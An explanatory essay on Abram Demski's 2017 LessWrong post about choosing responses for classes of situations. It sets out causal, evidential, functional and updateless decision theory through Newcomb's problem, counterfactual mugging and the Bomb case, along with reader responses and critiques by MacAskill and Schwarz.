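# Abram Demski's "Placing Yourself as an Instance of a Class"

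## What does a reader need to know about decision theory first?

Abram Demski works on agent foundations, the study of what it means for an agent to reason and choose rationally. His profile at MATS, a research mentoring program, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE. His best-known work is *Embedded Agency* (2019), written with Scott Garrabrant, which surveys the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. In 2017 he published a short post called "Placing Yourself as an Instance of a Class" on LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In it, he advises people to ask what kind of situation they are in and which response would be best for situations of that kind, rather than fitting a response to every detail of the case in front of them. A *class of situations* is a set of situations that a person treats as alike in order to choose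 one response to all of them. An *instance* is a particular situation or decision in such a class.

The advice comes out of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and what it believes. Most decision theorists start from expected utility. The agent scores each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. The theories below all use this method, but they disagree about what "if" means in the question "How likely is this outcome if I do that?" The disagreement usually makes no difference to the choice, but it starts to matter when somebody else has predicted the choice or is making the same one.

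### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. You stand in front of two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied you and put the million in the closed box only if she predicted that you would one-box. Her predictions are right 99% of the time. The contents of the box are already fixed when you choose.

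| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers find the million 99 times in 100, so they average $990,000. Two-boxers collect $1,000 99 times in 100 and $1,001,000 the other time, so they average $11,000. With these prizes, one-boxers come out ahead on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

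But whether the closed box is full or empty, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Nothing you do now can change which column of the table you are in, so this reasoning favors taking both.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. Learning that you had one-boxed would be very good news, because you could then be 99% confident that the million is there. So EDT recommends one-boxing.

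*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act with the best effects. A follower of CDT knows that her act has no effect on the closed box, so she treats the chance that it is full as fixed while she compares her options. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever that chance is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so she typically gets only $1,000. If asked why she isn't rich, she can reply that the predictor rewards irrational people and that nobody should blame a rational person for getting the worse boxes.

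Philosophers have debated this for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus, according to Neal (2026) in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Neal sides with CDT and argues that it is rational to take both boxes against the kind of predictor someone could actually build, which would exploit statistical patterns in how people choose.

EDT has a problem case of its own, the smoking lesion, even though the money may seem to favor EDT. Imagine that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion in the arteries both makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. You value smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. Abstaining would be strong evidence that you don't have the lesion, so EDT in its standard form recommends that you abstain. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining would have no effect on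 whether you have the lesion. Most people feel that CDT is right in this case.

### One procedure, many instances

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), under which the same agent can one-box and smoke. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a procedure, a fixed way of getting from beliefs and goals to an action, rather than as a choice of physical act. She asks which output of that procedure would have the best results.

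Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one correctly showing some other number while the other correctly shows 7336, because both displays depend on the same sum. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It holds when two physical systems compute the same function, so that what they do depends on that function's output. Ordinary cause and effect is a special case of it, but mere coincidence is not. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

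To predict someone's choice of boxes well, the predictor needs a model of her that produces the same conclusions she reaches, and that model is a second calculator. When a follower of FDT imagines her procedure returning "one box," she therefore imagines both that she takes one box and that the predictor very probably foresaw it and put in the million, for an average of $990,000. When she imagines it returning "both boxes," the closed box is very probably empty, and the average is $11,000. So she takes one box. She thinks it foolish to imagine her own answer changing while an accurate calculation of that answer stays the same, and she doesn't need to believe that a signal travels into the past.

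The lesion, by contrast, contains no model of anybody and computes no decision, so she holds her chance of cancer fixed and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lesion problem is "badly confused" and would like philosophers to drop it, partly because it requires people not to know their own desires. The contrast is still useful for reading Demski because it shows that two events can reliably occur together without being two instances of one decision.

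The point is easiest to see when the other party is a copy. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, your opponent is your perfect psychological twin, who weighs the same considerations in the same way. You are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If you both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000, and if you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

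A follower of CDT defects, because her choice has no causal effect on her twin's and defecting pays her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. A follower of FDT notices that her twin is going through the same reasoning and will make the same choice. She therefore compares only two outcomes, a million dollars each or a thousand each, and cooperates. EDT also recommends cooperating, because it would be evidence that her twin cooperates too. The amounts are the same as in the table above, with new labels, and the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

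This is the step that matters for Demski's post. Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) defines it as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm," so one decision settles every case in which the algorithm runs. Philosophers already had a distinction for this, between types and tokens. A *type* is the general thing, such as the word "the," and a *token* is one occurrence of it on a page. A follower of CDT imagines changing one token, her own act here and now, while a follower of FDT imagines changing the type and therefore every token.

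Two reasoners most clearly count as running one procedure when one is an exact copy of the other. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein also allow the other player to run only a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, which leaves open how close it must be. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two robots with the same code and the same experiences should act as if it were steering both, and they answer that it depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself." There is also no general method yet for working out from observation what depends on what in the required sense. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

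They nevertheless apply it to ordinary life. Suppose getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to you and takes forty trips to the gym, and you would pay $1,000 to skip each one. No single trip makes you fit. A follower of CDT who sees no way to bind her future self skips today, and skips again next week for the same reason. A follower of FDT sees that next week's decision will be just like this one, so she treats her choice as one between always going and never going. She goes, because skipping all forty trips is worth only $40,000 to her. The same reasoning works across people. Suppose ten agents will each gain $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. If they know that they all reason alike, each can vote expecting the others to do the same.

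The gym case is already close to what Demski recommends, but it depends heavily on the condition that today's decision and tomorrow's have no relevant differences. People are not exact copies of themselves from week to week. You might have a cold today, or a deadline, and FDT alone doesn't determine whether that is a relevant difference or an excuse.

FDT is also a minority view among academics. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, by a published decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, grants that the theory may have problems with its definitions and tries to build a better-defined version. Neal holds that, on the usual assumptions, CDT is right to recommend defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and staying home rather than voting in a large election. But Neal makes an exception for Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by fully simulating your thoughts, and the simulation would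 be conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. Your choice may then determine what is in the box, so even CDT recommends taking only one box.

### Policy, prior and updateless

So far the agent has chosen without seeing what the predictor did. Gary Drescher devised a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees that both boxes are full. In this example, the agent walks in and sees the million.

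CDT and EDT now agree that you should take everything, because you can see the money and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. But the predictor foresees this reasoning, so people who would take everything almost always find an empty box.

Three terms describe the alternative. A *policy* is a rule, chosen as a whole, that says what to do for each possible observation. "If the box is full, take it alone; if it's empty, take the $1,000" is a policy. The *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before she observes anything. Here it includes the 99% chance that the predictor reads her correctly, but not the sight of the million. An agent is *updateless* if she chooses the policy that looks best from the prior and then follows it whatever she observes. From the prior, the policy quoted above is worth $990,010 on average, while always taking both boxes is worth $11,000. So the updateless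 agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when she sees the million. FDT gives the same recommendation. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this conclusion is odd, but defend it by arguing that agents who act this way end up with more money.

A less exotic example comes from LessWrong's page on updateless decision theory. Alice warns Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. He steals something small. Carrying out the threat now would take effort and gain her nothing, so CDT recommends letting it go. But Bob would never have stolen from someone he knew would follow through. Before the theft, following through may therefore have been a good policy for Alice, provided that it deters most people from stealing and she rarely has to do it. Roughly, an updateless agent does what she would have wanted to commit to beforehand, even if she never made the commitment.

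An updateless agent can still use evidence, though the word "updateless" misleadingly suggests otherwise. Its policy can give a different response to every possible observation. Wei Dai, who started this line of theory, gave the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an agent has to state the probability that the next ball will be red. The best policy chosen in advance is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left. This takes every earlier draw into account and gives the same answer as ordinary updating.

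### From timeless to functional decision theory

The three theories in this family developed from one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the first, *timeless decision theory* (TDT), on LessWrong in 2009 and wrote it up as *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Its slogan was that agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation they implement. Yudkowsky was slow to publish the details, so in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) combined ideas from the forum with some new ones into an alternative, which became *updateless decision theory* (UDT).

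The difference is that an agent who follows TDT updates on her observations before calculating what to do, so she gives no weight to the good that her policy would have done had events gone differently. LessWrong's reference page *Timeless Decision Theory*, which Demski last edited in February 2025, calls this the theory's fundamental mistake. FDT came later, as an attempt to state what TDT and UDT had in common. Yudkowsky and Soares invited Dai to co-author the FDT paper, but he declined because he wanted UDT to stay closer to EDT, whereas the paper extended the causal approach from physical causes to logical ones.

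Readers still classify FDT in different ways. According to LessWrong, the 2017 paper leaves open whether the agent should update. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) instead treats FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, but set it aside to keep the exposition simple.

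## What does the post argue, and how did readers respond?

Demski posted "Placing Yourself as an Instance of a Class" on October 3, 2017. The post is short and drew little response. On GreaterWrong (2017), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, it has 36 points and five comments, tying it for 25th among that October's posts. The month's top post, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence," has 153 points and 72 comments.

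Demski published a direct follow-up, "That's a Thing!", on October 16, which has only five points and two comments on GreaterWrong. He published two more posts on November 24. "Gears Level & Policy Level" did better than the original, with 63 points and eight comments on GreaterWrong, while "Timeless Modesty?" got 17 points and two comments.

### The saver and the doodad

In one of the post's examples, a person trying to save money sees a doodad they would like to buy. Demski describes three ways to reason about the purchase and assigns them to a fool, a wise person and a very wise person. Demski reprinted the passage in *That's a Thing!*, along with a reader's reaction.

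The fool reasons that this is just one purchase, that its price is small compared with the whole budget, and that they can still meet the target by saving a little more elsewhere. All of this may be true, but it will be just as true of the next doodad and the one after that. The promise to save a little more elsewhere is especially weak, because the fool can make it every time but can cut other spending only so far.

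The wise person expects to reason the same way next time. If she allows herself this exception, she will allow herself similar ones later, "until the exception becomes the rule" and the money is gone. So she asks which general policy she prefers. She prefers saving, which means saving in this case too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tempting $15 doodad turns up three times a week. The fool compares $15 with a month's income and finds it trivial, while the wise person compares $2,340 a year with whatever she is saving for.

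Her prediction about her later self can be read in two ways, and Demski's wording fits both. She may mean that buying the doodad today would weaken her habit of saving and so cause more purchases. Causal decision theory can already account for that effect. Or she may mean that the same reasoning produces today's choice and the later ones, so that she is in effect choosing all of them now. That is the reasoning of functional decision theory, as in the case of the forty trips to the gym. The two readings have different implications for a person whose habits wouldn't be affected by a single purchase. She would lose the causal reason to abstain but keep the other one as long as her later choices really were like this one.

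The very wise person sometimes buys on impulse, but she sets her standard high enough that these purchases average only a few dollars a week. To judge whether an item meets it, she quickly considers how rare it is for something at this price to be at least this appealing, and she usually decides not to buy.

Her rule is stricter than it sounds. Suppose she allows herself $5 a week, and the $15 doodads still turn up three times a week. She can afford one every three weeks and will see nine in that time, so she should buy a doodad only if it is the best of about nine. She has to remember fairly how much she wanted the other eight, which is hard while she is holding the ninth. If she gets it wrong, she ends up acting like the fool.

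The very wise person also shows that Demski isn't recommending rigid rules. She considers two details of the case, the price and how much she wants the thing, but she has decided in advance which details count and what threshold they must meet.

### Does the situation have to be transparent?

One reader asked whether the method works only if "the logic of the situation is transparent." The reader wasn't sure what Demski meant by the logic of the situation, and offered two guesses at the method. The first was to imagine the different situations that could call for a decision, including ones that never arise, and then work out which one you are in. The second was to settle on a policy for every reasonably likely scenario, and then see which one has come up.

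Either procedure would be very hard for a person in a shop to follow. Settling a response to every scenario in advance is close to what an updateless agent does, and it is manageable in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where there are only two possible observations and somebody has explained the rules. But nobody gives the saver a list of scenarios or tells her which of her future choices will go the same way as this one.

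Demski agreed that the method works only to the extent that the logic of the situation is transparent. But he had in mind something more modest than either of the reader's guesses. He wrote that, in practice, people seem to gain a lot just from working out what sort of situation they are in, without identifying the exact one.

This makes the concession less damaging than it looks, because recognizing "a small purchase I hadn't planned" takes much less insight than working out everything that depends on this particular purchase. Some insight is still necessary, since a saver who classifies the doodad as "equipment for work" can follow her policy on work equipment perfectly and still waste her money.

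Demski admitted that his advice is "somewhat odd" and may feel like throwing away information, but he gave two reasons for following it. The first is that people tend to overfit the details of a situation, meaning they overestimate how much they can gain by attending to them. The second is that deciding on general policies, instead of making special cases, helps people coordinate with themselves and with others.

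### When do the details cost more than they are worth?

In statistics, a model with enough adjustable parts can overfit, meaning that it matches every point in its data, including variation due to chance, and then predicts new points badly. A person overfits in the same sense when she gives weight to details that don't help her choose better.

The advice to ignore details is odd because an ideal reasoner can't expect to do worse by looking at free information in ordinary problems where nobody is predicting her. She would simply give useless details no weight. So this argument for deciding by class depends on the mistakes that real people make, and its strength depends on how often they make them and how much harm they do.

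An invented example, not one of Demski's, shows how often someone must misjudge ordinary cases before a strict rule works better than deciding case by case. A woman wants to be in bed by eleven. On ten of 100 nights, staying up is the better choice, say because an old friend is in town, and gains her 3 points. On the other 90, staying up loses her 1 point. If she always keeps to her bedtime, she scores zero. If she decides night by night, she gains 30 points by staying up on all ten exceptions, but she loses a point for each ordinary night she misjudges. The strict rule is therefore better only if she misjudges more than 30 of those nights.

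If she misjudges half of the ordinary nights, she loses 45 points to gain 30, so the rule would have been better. If she misjudges only a fifth, she loses 18 to gain 30, so the rule would have been a mistake. In general, if she misjudges a share *e* of them, her score is 30 − 90*e*, which is zero when *e* is one third.

An error rate of one third is quite high. At that rate, a woman stays up late on 40 nights out of 100 and has a good reason on only ten of them. At least on these numbers, someone who is only a little lenient with herself is better off without the rule.

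However, the result depends heavily on the numbers. If only five of the 100 nights are real exceptions, worth 15 points in all, the rule does better than her own judgment once she misjudges about 16% of the other nights, or fewer if she also misses some real exceptions. If there are ten real exceptions, each worth 9 points, the rule can't beat her judgment, because even staying up every night would leave her no worse off than never staying up. The case for a fixed rule is therefore strongest where real exceptions are rare and not very valuable, as may be true of bedtimes and doodads. A fixed rule would be a poor way to decide whether to take somebody to the hospital, where exceptions can matter a great deal.

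She can also copy the very wise saver and set a high bar for exceptions. Suppose the bar rules out two of the ten real exceptions but lets through only nine of the 90 ordinary nights.

| How she decides | Real exceptions taken | False exceptions taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bedtime | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Night by night, misjudging half | 10 | 45 | −15 |
| Night by night, misjudging a fifth | 10 | 18 | +12 |
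| High bar | 8 | 9 | +15 |

The bar does best here, even though it makes her miss two evenings she would have been right to enjoy. A real person might not be able to hold to it, because the person applying it at eleven at night is also the one who wants to stay up.

Demski's reply asserts that people overfit but gives no evidence of how badly. Psychologists have found that people usually underestimate how long a task will take. This is a relevant mistake, since "this will only take twenty minutes" is a common reason for staying up. But the finding doesn't establish that anyone misjudges more than a third of their ordinary nights, and the rate surely differs between people and between kinds of decision. Readers who want to use the overfitting argument have to estimate their own rate, perhaps by writing down their exceptions for a month and then reviewing them.

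### Coordinating with yourself

The argument from coordination applies even to people with good judgment. A saver who needs $2,000 by December for a trip might always know exactly how much she will enjoy a doodad and what it will do to her budget. No single $15 purchase will decide whether she goes, so she correctly judges each one worth making on its own, but together they make her miss the trip. Restraint today helps only if she can count on being restrained in November as well, and a policy lets her treat all of those decisions as one choice.

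Demski mentions coordination with other people only in a parenthesis. An everyday example would be two friends who agree to run together on Tuesdays. If each decides every week whether the weather and her mood justify going, neither can rely on the other being there, and soon it isn't worth going for either of them. Following a known policy would make each friend easier to plan around, even if her week-to-week judgment were excellent.

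The overfitting and coordination arguments apply in different cases. Overfitting can be a reason to decide by class even when a person will never face the decision again and how she makes it affects nobody else. A manager who hires one employee in her life may still do better with a standard checklist than with her impressions of the candidate. This argument depends on the limits of human judgment, and it would hold just as well if causal decision theory were correct. The coordination argument is the one connected to functional and updateless decision theory, because in coordination the value of one choice depends on other choices that come from the same reasoning.

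### Lauren Lee's hungry shopper

Lauren Lee responded to the doodad passage on Facebook. Lee thought a shopper could do better than even the very wise person by noticing which cues in the surroundings explain why the impulse arose. For instance, Lee considered being in a grocery store while hungry a different class of situation from being there while full, and wanted to treat the two somewhat separately. Lee had probably learned this distinction by noticing, over time, a pattern of buying more when hungry.

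To find such patterns more generally, Lee proposed that whenever your surroundings change, such as when you walk into a store, see something cool or feel a desire arise, you predict what you will do over the next 15 to 60 minutes. Lee claimed that you already have most of the information you need, and that predicting forces you to review it. If your behavior then surprises or disappoints you, you look for the trigger you missed. Lee also doubted that people can do much to reprogram their response to exactly the same state, and thought they change their actions mostly by changing which triggers they pay attention to and how much weight they give them.

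This puts a detail back in for a good reason. Unlike the fool's story about why this doodad is special, hunger is something the shopper can observe at the door, before she has anything to rationalize, and check against what she bought on earlier trips. But Lee's exercise finds the details that predict what a person *will* do, which may not be the ones that bear on what she *should* do. Hunger makes her buy more without making the purchases any better, so if she treats hungry trips as a separate class, it makes sense to set a higher bar for buying on them.

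Demski agreed with Lee and drew a more general problem from the reply, which is that you can't react to a thing until some part of you recognizes that it is a thing. He cited another writer, Conor, who described noticing an annoying pattern only the seventh time it happened. He also wrote that taking the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases have gone, gets you nowhere "if you have the wrong categories." This is the reader's worry about transparency again, applied to the class instead of the particular situation, and this time Demski had no reply to it. He suspected that no advice on finding better categories would stick until the problem had a good name. He considered "reification," "ontology" and "concept formation," called them all bad names, and settled for the time being on "That's a thing!"

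One post he cited, by Grognor, discusses why people mistakenly treat different things as the same (lumping) more easily than they treat the same thing as different (splitting). This seems to be a problem for Demski's advice to think in broader classes. The fool makes a splitting error by treating this purchase as unlike all the others, and the remedy is to lump it with them. If people are already more prone to lumping, the advice could make things worse.

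However, both claims can be true of the same shopper. She may lump all her trips together, never noticing that the ones she makes hungry differ from the ones she makes full, while giving far too much weight to today's doodad being half price. She needs to draw the first distinction and drop the second, but she can't work that out from the advice to "respond to the class".

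## How far does updateless decision theory support the advice?

The saver in Demski's post needs to know which details of her situation to respond to and which to ignore. Followers of updateless decision theory choose whole policies, so the theory gives her a reason to choose her responses together, but not to ignore any details. The advice to ignore some of them therefore needs another justification.

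### From one response to a whole policy

Under Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, an agent picks its response to one observation at a time. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule roughly like this:

π(o) = argmaxₐ E(u | π(o) = a)

Here o is what the agent observes, a is an action open to it, and u is the utility of the outcome. The agent's policy is π, so π(o) is its response to o. E is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by the prior, and "argmax" picks the action that makes this average highest. In other words, the agent picks the action that gives the highest average utility if it takes that action whenever it sees o. A follower of EDT would average only over the cases in which o happens.

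Dai soon found a bug. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that must press a red or a green button. You then erase its memory of the press, tell it this is the second try, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. It knows these rules throughout.

Pressing green twice is best. But an agent using UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to "this is the second try," and has to guess what it does on the first. If it thinks it presses red on the first try with probability r, then pressing red on the second has an expected value of 5r dollars, and pressing green has an expected value of 10(1 − r) dollars. Red looks better whenever r is above two thirds, so an agent that starts with such a prior can end up pressing red twice and getting $5 instead of $10.

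Dai's fix, in 2010, was to choose all the responses at once. This is UDT 1.1, where p stands for any possible policy:

π = argmaxₚ E(u | π = p)

The agent now compares "green both times" with "red both times" and with the two mixtures, and takes the $10.

Demski and colleagues note in a footnote that if the two tries had looked exactly alike, UDT 1.0 would have pressed green every time, because one choice would have settled both presses. So an agent that can choose only one response at a time can sometimes coordinate with itself by treating two situations as one.

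Lumping the situations together handles the buttons, but it works only when the same response suits both situations. In the example Dai used to introduce the bug, two identical agents receive different inputs and do best by giving different outputs, so they would be sure to fail if they overlooked the difference in their inputs. UDT 1.1 handles both problems.

Nobody can run UDT 1.1 on all the decisions in a life, because there are too many policies to compare. Suppose a shopper notices ten yes-or-no details about each doodad and can either buy it or leave it. She has 1,024 possible observations, so there are 2^1024 possible policies, a number with 309 digits. Demski and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect even a powerful agent to settle every response in one big computation. Thinking in classes can be seen as a rough substitute for that computation.

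### Counterfactual mugging

The button example shows why an agent might choose its responses together. Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, tests whether the agent should stick to those choices after learning that it will lose money by doing so.

Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. You know all this, and the coin has landed tails.

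Followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay, because once they know the coin came up tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

CDT and EDT are in an awkward position here, because their followers would have agreed beforehand to pay. In LessWrong's version, Omega uses a detailed scan of the agent to make its prediction. Before the scan, a follower of CDT would commit to paying, since the commitment would affect what the scan picks up. After the scan she would refuse, even before the coin toss. A follower of EDT would normally still agree at that point, and refuse only after seeing tails.

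One critic told Demski that the $4,950 average proves nothing, because it includes the world where the coin landed heads, and whether that world should still count is the point in dispute. Demski answered that people do decision theory ahead of time, while both outcomes are still possible, to guide their later choices. The critic thought this answered an easier question, about future muggings, and wanted to know what someone who never planned for a mugging should do when it is already happening.

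The critic has a point, but the saver can mostly ignore it. She will actually face her other purchases next week, so she can care about them without caring about a world that never happened.

### A policy can use every detail

The agent who pays Omega sees that the coin landed tails and does what its policy prescribes for tails, so it hasn't ignored the coin. As with Dai's urn, a policy may give a different response to every observation.

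UDT alone can't support the advice to think in broad classes. "Never buy a doodad" is a policy that gives the same response to every doodad, so an agent using UDT 1.1 already compares it with all the more detailed policies. The best of all these policies must be at least as good, judged by the prior, as the best one that ignores details. If it makes sense to buy only the blue doodads on rainy Thursdays, an ideal updateless agent will do that.

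Demski had told the philosopher William MacAskill that FDT is supposed to do well by expected utility as judged from the prior. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replied with a choice of sandwiches. Your prior was that you prefer avocado to hummus, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. MacAskill thought that by Demski's standard you should still order avocado, which is absurd.

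Demski replied that the best policy according to the prior is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Suppose you start out 70% confident that you prefer avocado to hummus, and getting your favorite is worth 1 point and the other sandwich nothing. Always ordering avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while tasting first and ordering your favorite has an expected value of 1. "I like hummus" and "I like avocado" are different observations, so a policy can respond to each separately, which here leads to the same choices as ordinary updating.

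An updateless agent gets its hummus because it attends to a detail. Demski's reply to MacAskill is convincing, but it also means that the advice "don't fit your response to the details" can't be derived directly from the theory.

The advice depends on the premises Demski gave in 2017, that people overfit and that they need to coordinate. Because people overfit, a person's detailed policy may be worse than her simple one, though an ideal agent's never would be. UDT supports choosing coordinated responses together, but whether those responses should also be *uniform* depends on the people. The two friends who run on Tuesdays could allow exceptions for frost, wind or a bad night's sleep. With perfect honesty and good memories, this might work better than a plain rule, but most friends would do better with the plain rule.

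### The bomb and the blackmailer

Critics also doubt that anyone should always follow the best prior policy. MacAskill's main example is Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she foresaw that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she foresaw this. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

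FDT recommends taking Left. From the prior, the policy of taking Right costs $100, while the policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor gets you wrong, a one in a trillion trillion chance, in which case you burn to death. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse for you than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. People routinely run much greater risks of dying to save $100. But in the example the bomb is already in Left, and MacAskill thinks you should clearly pay the $100. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the option that brings the most if you are certain what each one will bring.

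Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, made a similar complaint using a lower-stakes example. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no chance that anybody will ever blackmail you again. FDT recommends refusing, since people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls such recommendations "insane" because you are already being blackmailed, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

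Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of FDT end up richer. Among people who are already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. Followers of FDT come out ahead only if you also count how seldom they end up there, and even then someone might set out to punish them for their theory. (Defenders of FDT exclude that last case as unfair, because no way of deciding could do well in a world that penalizes it by name.)

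Demski's most useful suggestion for ordinary life is that an agent can get many of the benefits of FDT by caring about different things. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. If she cares about her twin's years as much as her own, silence is never worse, because the total is two years instead of ten if her twin is silent, and ten either way if her twin confesses. Likewise, someone too proud to give in to threats will refuse the blackmailer without a new decision theory. A saver who comes to enjoy thrift may similarly leave the doodad on the shelf.

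MacAskill offers another way to keep the advice without the theory. The standard for which acts are right can differ from the method a person should use to choose them. In chess, for example, checkmate decides who wins, but players do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out early. A follower of CDT can therefore decide by class because she expects this method to have good effects, and can drop it when she sees a bomb.

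One reply to Bomb, similar to Neal's exception for Newcomb's problem, is that you might be the predictor's simulation. If so, taking Left burns nobody and saves the real you $100. A reader discussing *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* called this the only argument for taking Left that made sense to them.

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied concedes more to the critics. Schmied starts from the fact that nearly everyone would commit in advance to refusing blackmail if they could, and argues that it would then be good to make one very general commitment now, to always do what it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who makes this "great commitment" acts just as a follower of FDT would, even when that means taking the bomb. But she needn't believe that taking the bomb is rational, because she takes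 it out of loyalty to her past self, who made a good bet and lost.

Schmied thinks people already do this on a small scale, as when someone decides at night to get up early and then does so despite not feeling like it. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment when facing a bomb is an open psychological question. Schmied also doubts that the reframing ultimately succeeds, and offers it mainly as a way for the two camps to talk to each other. Dai was unhappy with it. He didn't want to concede that people should make their future selves irrational until he had ruled out a better account of rationality, on which you do the rational thing every time.

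Loyalty to a past self is a more natural idea for the saver than subjunctive dependence. But it still doesn't settle which rule she should commit to, since she could choose a one-line rule or one with forty pages of exceptions.

### Are acts and policies separate questions?

MacAskill's chess example and Schmied's commitment both suggest that UDT doesn't conflict with CDT and EDT, because UDT is about which policy is best and the other two are about which act is best. Demski argues against this view in "Coherent Care," which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page dates to February 27, 2026.

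Part of Demski's argument is about what a decision problem is. If you think of decision theory as advice, a problem consists of one person's beliefs at one moment and the options open to her. Demski prefers to think like a designer, who puts a decision procedure into a situation and sees how well it does. The designer has to ask how an agent using that procedure would come to face the choice.

In the smoking lesion case, for example, if you follow CDT and know it, you expect people like you to smoke whether or not they have the lesion. The statistics linking smoking to cancer then can't be true of people like you, so the problem as described can't happen to you. Demski wants to judge ways of deciding by their average results, and only on problems where the agent's expectations match what really happens. By that measure, paying Omega is better.

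The other part is about what agents are. Demski says that when we call an animal an agent, we are pointing to many parts that serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and an animal's parts mostly don't work against each other. He thinks an agent is likewise, at its core, a collection of related decisions that fit together. Good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. Someone who calls an act "best" today even though it undoes what you were trying to do yesterday isn't considering the whole agent she is advising.

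This is the strongest support in Demski's later work for the idea behind his 2017 post, but he leaves a good deal open. An updateless agent needs a prior from somewhere, which he counts as a real disadvantage because CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs. He also allows that an agent might reasonably refuse Omega if it cares only about the actual world. Decisions can also share a purpose without being alike, just as skin and teeth do different jobs for the same body, so the argument favors a saver whose choices fit together over one who treats them all the same.

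### How much should you know when you choose the policy?

Whenever a person settles on a policy, she already knows some things and not others. Demski took up the formal version of this problem in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 1, 2017), two months after his post on classes. He considers an agent that reasons with a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs.

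The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its rough early beliefs to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes in the inductor's later, better beliefs and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and takes the action the program returns. It can still use everything it learns later, but only in ways the policy allows.

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that has thought only a little can't tell whether the digit is odd, so paying looks like a good policy. When the agent later works out that the digit is odd, it pays anyway. If it had worked out the digit *before* choosing a policy, it would have refused.

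Demski acknowledged the method's limits and called it a "dirty trick." The agent must choose its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns information it would do better not to react to, and he had no principled way of finding that moment. He was fairly sure that the method fails in the Troll Bridge problem, where a troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses it as an experiment. However slowly the agent's early thinking grows, it eventually finds a proof that convinces it never to cross for any other reason. The agent also can't change its policy after choosing it, so the method doesn't explain how an agent could keep thinking about which policy to use.

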